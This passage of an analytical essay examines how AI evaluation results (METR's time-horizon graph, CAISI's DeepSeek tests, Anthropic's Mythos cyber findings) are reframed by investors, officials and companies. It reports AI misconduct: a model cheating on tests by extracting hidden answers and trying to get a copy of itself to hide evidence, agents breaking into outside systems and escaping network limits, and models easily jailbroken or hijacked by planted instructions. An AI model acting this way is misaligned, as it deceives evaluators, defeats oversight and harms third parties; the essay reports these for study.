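where P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR plots h against each model's release date, and in its first paper, from 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

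The same curve yields horizons for other success rates. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) looked at the best model of the time, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. This matches k = 1, since 80% success means odds of four to one, and 15 minutes is a quarter of an hour. With the same k, 99% success means odds of 99 to one, and the horizon drops to about 36 seconds. The same model can therefore be described as handling one-hour tasks or half-minute tasks, depending on the success rate chosen.

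### What the time horizon leaves out

In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note on the METR website that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

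A five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human labour at a given success rate, not that it can work alone for five hours. Models usually finish much faster than people. A manager can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The 36-second figure above is doubtful, because a reliable estimate of a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each time band, with almost no faulty ones.

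The results come mostly from software and research tasks. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Ho relays a more extreme example from chess, where a similar analysis would have given early 1990s programs horizons of hours or days. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, broadly agreed with Ho and added that the rate of improvement also differs between domains.

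The January note calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. But the author stands by the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six to seven months, and by a straight extrapolation of it that reaches one month of work (167 hours) in 2030.

### One model, three horizons

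METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

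| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every seven months, a 24-fold increase takes more than two and a half years, so a single scoring decision changes the graph as much as all that progress would. The interval around 11.3 hours doesn't show this, because it reflects which tasks happened to be in the set and, like the interval for the leak sensor, leaves out all the testers' own decisions. Discarding the attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

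People with different aims could each cite a figure that METR published for GPT-5.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A sceptic could cite the first as a sign that progress had stalled, while a company raising money or a campaigner for emergency regulation could cite the second. All three would have to omit METR's caveat that it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

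METR did conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable way to judge a model when a test breaks down, but it is less independent than the test would have been.

### An investor's forecast

The clearest documented use of the graph by an investor is in *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It tells founders to bet on exponential growth in AI agents' performance on long tasks. Sequoia extends METR's seven-month doubling and concludes that by 2028 agents should "reliably" complete work that takes a human expert a day. It expects them to complete a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

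Sequoia's arithmetic is roughly right. It thinks agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes today. If that doubles every seven months, it reaches eight hours after four doublings (28 months), a working year of 2,000 hours after 12 (seven years), and a century of such years after almost 19 (about 11 years). METR's own extrapolation is faster, passing a month of work in 2030 and reaching a working year about two years later. Sequoia starts from a much lower figure than Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours, perhaps because it wanted a higher success rate.

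So the dates aren't the main problem. The essay goes beyond METR's evidence in what it says agents will be doing on those dates.

| Sequoia Capital | METR's January note |
|---|---|
| Agents will complete the tasks "reliably". | The tests can't support a 99% horizon, and the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. |
| Agents will do a year's work, then a century's. | Even horizons of months are speculative, partly because long jobs need collaboration. |
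| Founders in recruiting, medicine, law and other fields should plan for this. | The tasks are mostly software and research, and horizons elsewhere can be far shorter. |

The last point on Sequoia's curve is a task that would take a person a century, so it can't be based on a measurement of human time. Sequoia acknowledges in the essay that agents still fail and sometimes take the wrong approach. It doesn't ask anyone for money, but it encourages founders to plan more ambitious products, and as a venture capital firm it makes money by funding such founders.

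There is less evidence of this kind than the graph's fame would suggest. Sequoia's essay doesn't show that the firm made any particular investment because of METR, and investors rarely publish their reasons. Examples of people dropping qualifiers with nothing obvious to gain are much easier to find. The summary of a podcast episode with METR's founder, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, says that AI models have a 50% chance of completing "a task that would take an expert human an hour", without saying that the tasks are mostly software tasks. Thompson's article, which sets out to correct misunderstandings of the graph, says in its introduction that a new Anthropic model "could complete" computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, without giving the success rate.

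In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus blames social media posts for extending the result to tasks in general, and says METR's paper made no such claim. Sydney Von Arx of METR also told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Thompson quotes, that there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph".

Witkin partly blames METR. In its web summary, METR describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and predicts that within a decade agents will independently complete a large fraction of software tasks that now take people days or weeks. The January note warns readers not to take a time horizon as how long an AI can work independently, but the summary had made that misreading easy.

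### How good are the human times?

Witkin mainly objects to the measurement itself. METR's graph is based on 286 successful human attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for speed and success. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewards slowness. He also points to a small comparison in which METR's own engineers, working on code they maintained, were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. If a specialist can do a "five-hour" task in one hour, a model that completes it saves an employer only one hour.

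The direction of the pay effect is less certain than Witkin suggests. Ho thinks the same scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early to move on to better-paid tasks. METR adds in its January note that treating failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the measured times. The comparison with METR's engineers is harder to answer, though it mostly affects what "five hours" means.

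METR responds that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every human completion time is ten times too long, every horizon shrinks tenfold and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be equal, because expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

A hypothetical error can test this. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, which this correction would reduce to 1,000. There would then be three-quarters as many doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 9.3. That growth is slower but still exponential, so Witkin's claim that we learn "almost nothing" from the graph looks too strong.

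His criticism is a bigger problem for claims about recent acceleration, which depend on the longest tasks. The January note concedes that if METR has misjudged the length of those tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The usual confidence intervals don't cover this error because METR fixes the human times before calculating the intervals.

Witkin also estimates that about a third of the 97 tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. None of the models in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which most resembles real work. METR had published that result itself. It did not comment to Transformer before the article appeared, but in the January note it discusses many of the same points and accepts that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade.

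### The government's test of DeepSeek

METR doesn't control who uses its graph. In the second case, the evaluator's own department announced the results and drew political conclusions from them on the same day.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

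NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

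NIST claims in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the text beneath it compares the best DeepSeek model with only one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's main model. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, then reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. This mistake favoured DeepSeek, because if the American model costs $65, DeepSeek costs $100, which is 54% more.

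In disclaimers that MeriTalk quotes from the report, CAISI called the results preliminary, said its measurements had known methodological limitations, and wrote that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the report was "clear that American AI dominates".

### From three models to foreign AI

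Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This claim goes far beyond CAISI's results, which cover three models from one company in one country and are not evidence about French or Canadian models. He added that the Department of Commerce would ensure continued American leadership by setting standards and driving innovation. This is close to Boswell's legitimising use, because the department is citing its agency's expertise to show its own importance.

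The announcement also said that DeepSeek trailed in adoption, but treated the nearly 1,000% rise in downloads since January as part of the danger. Both can be true, because a small number can grow quickly. But an official who wants Americans to avoid Chinese models can use either claim to support that position.

Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win more support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and for future laws against harmful AI from foreign adversaries. Axios presented the report as strengthening the case for efforts already under way in Congress, which makes this substantiating use. Some of the findings support the bill much more than others. An agent that is easy to hijack is a hazard on a computer that holds government email. DeepSeek's lower scores in software engineering are no reason to ban it, and higher scores would have done little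 to reassure people worried about where its data goes.

Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He says that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, and that CAISI blurred the distinction between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to servers in China, and running a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. The distinction is right and matters for any law, but it doesn't refute CAISI's security findings, because a downloaded model can still be easy to jailbreak or hijack.

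Hartford complains that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common in models anyone can download. CAISI did test one such American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model is a weak basis for comparison. He also objects that outsiders can't check CAISI's private benchmarks. Witkin criticised METR because its public tasks may have leaked into training data. Keeping a test private so that developers can't train on it also prevents readers from repeating it, so an evaluator can't fully satisfy both critics.

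The report's defenders thought it confirmed what they had long suspected. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models are easier to subvert, more likely to push the Communist Party's narratives, and spreading fast. The jailbreak and hijacking results support the first claim for DeepSeek. A later article in Just Security used CAISI's tests to argue against Chinese AI, but acknowledged that users can inspect open models and run them entirely on American hardware.

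### What independence protects

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek and of the American developers, but it has an interest in American success. Its web page lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among its tasks. A later evaluation is some evidence that this interest doesn't bias its measurements. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but also that it was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. The finding on cost was the opposite of the message in the September heading, and CAISI would have had little reason to publish it if its only aim were to give its minister talking points.

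METR's independence is limited in another way. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR is also asking for more access. It argues that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule out that a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Evaluators placed inside companies might have that access. The cheating METR observed is decent support for its request, because METR also learned of incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

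Neither evaluator could stop others from reading too much into its results, but each could make that easier or harder. METR put its doubts about Sol in the summary, beside the three numbers, and Transformer reported in its headline that the testers couldn't measure the model. CAISI put its disclaimers in the report, but opened its announcement with the claim that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, followed by the Secretary's statement. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) widened the finding from DeepSeek to Chinese models in its headline.

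## AI risk findings as a claim to authority

The US Commerce Secretary used his agency's tests of a Chinese company's models to argue for American ones. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a danger in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged how dangerous the model was, kept it off general sale, and chose which organisations could use it to get a head start on protecting themselves. In other industries, a regulator makes these decisions.

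Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to gain influence. A company can also gain from underestimating the danger, because a finding that a model is safe leaves the company free to sell it. Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview contain findings of both danger and safety.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) described a "striking leap" in a model's test scores. The model was especially good at computer security. It could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, which helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale and offered it only for defensive work.

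Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said it did this because such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026).

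According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, included a condition that the announcement left out. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If that rate held for the remaining reports, thousands of the flaws would be severe.

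Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that "thousands" rested on just 198 manual reviews. Anthropic sent the most severe reports to human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not a random sample of everything the model had found. That is a bigger problem than the sample's size, since the Wilson interval for 89% of 198 runs from about 84% to 93%.

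Outsiders couldn't check the rest, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of several unreleased reports. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Readers will eventually be able to use the fingerprints to confirm that Anthropic had those reports in April, but not to judge how serious the flaws are.

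### Khlaaf's objections

The most precise objections came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. She said Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates. She added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check its claims independently. Ajder, quoted in the same article, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

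Khlaaf was right about the false-positive rates. The 89% figure measured agreement about severity, and Anthropic had not published a general figure for how often the model reported a flaw that didn't exist. It published one six weeks later in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May. By then reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical.

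| What the reviewers found | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real flaw of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| A real flaw, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| No real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

The model had given 6,202 flaws one of its top two ratings. If 62.4% of those ratings are correct, about 3,900 of the flaws are severe, so "thousands" was probably right. But the model had overrated or invented more than a third of the flaws that reviewers checked, which readers had little reason to expect from the April figures. By then, banks and regulators had been responding to the announcement for weeks. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported in April that German banks were consulting the authorities and that the Bank of England had intensified its testing of AI risks.

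Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools is harder to meet. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at turning a known flaw into a working attack (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. The number of severe flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

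The maintainers of curl, a software library, had reportedly used several other AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is unusually well tested, so this is weak evidence about ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately.

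### The British government's tests

The best reply to Khlaaf's point about access came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that Anthropic had allowed to test the model. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

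The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but it couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still thought the model was "a big deal".

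In May the institute tested what it called a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

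Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The model also may not have improved after its announcement. Epoch AI says that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, and that some early tests used a weaker version. People who called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 may have been reading results for that earlier version.

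Within weeks, an outside body, the AI Security Institute, confirmed a substantial part of the danger and stated the limits of its findings. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that both models had exceeded the institute's earlier trends, but that it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. Anthropic still chose which outsiders got access. In April, the law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had received any access.

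### The June release

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two models. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked or limited help in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, went to a small group of vetted partners.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in April that Anthropic "showed some admirable restraint", though he suspected the danger was smaller than it sounded. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* concluded that governments needed to oversee releases, because otherwise everyone depends on individual chief executives. By June, Marcus was much harsher. *The revenge of Claude Mythos* described a routine of "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the April warning.

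On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other company yet had safeguards that could reliably stop people from using such models to do serious damage. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. The timing is awkward, but Anthropic had also said in May that it planned a general release "in the near future" once its safeguards were ready, so they may have been nearly finished by then.

Marcus wrote that anyone could now use Mythos for the right price. That was true of Fable 5, which was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added, but not of Mythos 5 itself. If the safeguards work, Anthropic withheld the dangerous abilities from the public in both April and June, but if they are easy to get round, the company released in June what it had called too dangerous in April.

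The rise in valuation doesn't prove what Anthropic's motive was, because sales were growing very fast that year and investors had reasons to pay more whatever the company said about danger. The absence of a disaster also doesn't show that the warning was false, since the restriction may have helped to prevent one.

### GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse the text it produced. *Mythical monster* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released the model later that year without any catastrophe. This precedent makes it reasonable to ask for evidence when Amodei's present company, Anthropic, gives a similar warning. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that OpenAI acted on a general precaution because it didn't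 know what effect text on demand would have. Anthropic, however, could point to specific software flaws that the software's makers could confirm and fix.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by backing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks made the accusation six months before the Mythos announcement, but the same suspicion could apply to the Mythos findings.

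California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic had endorsed that September, is a poor example of regulatory capture because its main duties fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors, not on start-ups. As CMS describes it, the law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't explicitly forbid releasing a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

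Anthropic could gain influence without a new law. A government that wanted to understand the danger had to talk to the company that held the model. Marcus mentions "hushed meetings in Washington". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access for about 150 more organisations on 2 June, refers to several weeks of close collaboration with the US government. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, admired the restriction and said people were lucky that a public-spirited company had this technology. As Boswell's theory of legitimising use predicts, the finding made Anthropic look like a suitable body to decide.

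However, the company did not keep control for long. Announcements on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* record that Mythos 5 became unavailable and that Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organisations, after the government approved this and lifted export controls. The announcements do not link the controls to the April findings. But a developer that needs official permission to supply its own model has not captured its regulator, and a company that publicly calls its product dangerous should expect governments to take an interest.

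Security vendors and company security chiefs, like Anthropic, had something to gain from alarm. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that they have a "rational incentive" to stress the worst consequences of a new development. A security chief may lose their job for failing to predict an attack but rarely suffers for predicting one that never comes. A warning can therefore become more alarming as people pass it on, even if its first author was careful.

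### When a finding of low risk brings more freedom

Anthropic warned of the model's hacking skills in its system card, but also concluded there that catastrophic risks "remain low". In a footnote, it said that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had written for catastrophic risks. Those rules would have allowed a general release, so Anthropic withheld the model in April at its own discretion and could have reversed that decision at any time.

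People are less suspicious of a low-risk finding than of an alarming one because it makes duller news, but the developer may benefit from it more directly. In the United States, as CMS explains, the decision to release a model is largely up to the company. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess a model's risks and may release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. In both places the developer makes the first judgement, which determines whether it can start selling the model.

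Anthropic admitted that this judgement was getting harder to support with measurements. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the most objective tests, so they could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. The remaining evidence was performance trends, which the company called "highly noisy", and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Two of the resulting decisions show how much was left to interpretation.

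One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that can "significantly help" teams with some expertise make biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they make people more productive in general. It instead looked for help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and found that the model fell short. The narrower reading is defensible, since a good search engine might meet the literal threshold. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose how to read it, tested its own model against it, and said it would probably revise the policy to match its reading.

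The other concerned AI that speeds up AI research, with a threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic had seen its models improve faster than their earlier trend, as such a speed-up would predict, but it attributed the gains to other causes. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In its prospectus later that year, the company told investors that its own use of AI compounded its gains. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic had an incentive to report a small effect in its risk assessment and a large one when selling shares.

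A reassuring test can also come too early. Before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first, of whether the model might cause damage. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. A pass on a short review was weak evidence, like a pass on the lenient test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, though Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the later behaviour.

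The June release depended on reassurance about safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card for the new models that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Independent testers then had trouble evaluating the public model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This shows that the safeguards were often triggered, but not whether they would stop a determined attacker. Khlaaf's point about access also applies here, because outsiders need to be able to test claims that a model is safe enough as much as claims that it is dangerous.

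### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change added the comparison with rivals to the policy. The reasoning is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, it loses its influence over the technology and the world may be no safer. But the rule can fail when several companies adopt it. If two developers are level and each will pause only when it is clearly ahead, neither will pause, however worrying their findings are. The rule therefore gives no protection in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

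Anthropic says the new policy still requires it to report whether a model has crossed certain thresholds, and now also requires it to publish regular assessments of the overall risk from its models. Readers get more information, but it is less likely to stop anything. In comments on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" with which it had marketed itself. She also argued that the policy had from the start concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots cause now.

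The new policy, which loosened the company's promise to stop, took effect on the same day that staff began using Mythos Preview, a model the company would soon consider too dangerous to sell. No public evidence shows that one event caused the other.

### Restraint that cost something

Several events in the summer and autumn of 2026 don't fit the claim that companies report danger only to sell products or gain influence. Companies with only those motives would avoid findings that stopped their own work.

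In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got past its network restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

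Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Decision | What it cost | How it may also have helped the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Nine weeks without general sales, up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Publicity, goodwill, and closer ties with large customers |
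| OpenAI delays training | Lost time on its next models | Time to repair its controls after an attack by its own agents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales from a planned release | Less risk of lawsuits and of another public failure |
| Anthropic pauses training environments | Several weeks of work in those environments | A response to show customers and officials after the breaches |

There is no reliable public figure for what any of these decisions cost. Even the $100 million in credits overstates the expense, because credits cost a company less than their face value. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so the programme could also bring in revenue. Anthropic was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model in April.

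The shelved model is stronger evidence, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, whereas it can sell a restricted one to selected customers at a high price. OpenAI did have GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, so it gave up less revenue. It also faced a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so even executives who cared only about profit had reason to be careful.

How much a costly decision reveals depends on whether an insincere company would have made it too. Let q be the probability, before the decision, that a company sincerely believes its own warning. Let s be the chance that a sincere company would hold its model back, and i the chance that an insincere one would. After the company holds back, the probability that it is sincere is

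qs / (qs + (1 − q)i)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 50% chance of being sincere and that 90% of sincere companies would hold a model back. If 60% of insincere companies would also do so, because the publicity is worth the lost sales, then holding a model back raises the probability that the company is sincere only to 60%. If just 10% of insincere companies would, the probability rises to 90%. Withholding Mythos Preview is probably closer to the first case, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to the second. Legal pressure makes holding back weaker evidence of sincerity, because it gives insincere companies another reason to do it.

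### A warning or a bid for influence

A developer can sincerely believe a warning, and accept large losses to issue it, and still be wrong, while an opportunist can publicise a real danger. Replication and error rates help to judge the finding, whereas losses and binding rules are more useful for judging the company.

On the first question, the Mythos warning held up fairly well. The British tests supported the claim about attacks within weeks, and the error rates that Anthropic published in May supported the claim about the number of flaws. Neither supported the most extreme headlines. The error rates would have been more useful in April, when officials had to decide how worried to be. Anthropic could have arranged for a random sample of reports to be checked, then published the share that were false without revealing any of the flaws.

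The evidence about Anthropic itself is more mixed, since the company gave up some sales but also gained publicity and influence. It asked for stronger safety mechanisms across the industry in the same passage where it called current risks low, so the request rested on a forecast about later systems and did not depend on Mythos Preview being dangerous. Anthropic gave some evidence for the forecast, citing rare misbehaviour and mistakes in its own testing. Readers who reject the forecast can still accept the findings about software flaws.

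Binding rules would be the most informative, and they are the rarest. A rule binds a company if it specifies, before the test, which result will stop a release, and somebody else can tell whether that result has occurred. It should apply to the company that proposes it as well as to rivals, and the company shouldn't be able to change it once the result is known. Anthropic's old pledge came closer to this than the version that replaced it. OpenAI promised in September to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it kept that decision to itself.

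## Reforms that separate the evaluation from the request

AI companies rarely commit in advance to a result that would stop a release. Medical researchers routinely accept a similar constraint, because they have to state in a public register what they will count as success. Other reforms bring in outside data or reviewers. Each reform prevents some ways of reframing a finding but not others.

### Naming the outcome before the trial

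A large heart trial records many outcomes, including deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. Researchers who pick the main outcome after seeing the results can pick one because it improved. ClinicalTrials.gov, a register that Congress created through a 1997 law, makes this harder because researchers must declare their main outcome beforehand.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

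| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered before publication | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the earlier rate.

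Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Nearly all the later trials received money or donated drugs from companies, which should have produced more good results. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas individual investigators had started most of the earlier ones.

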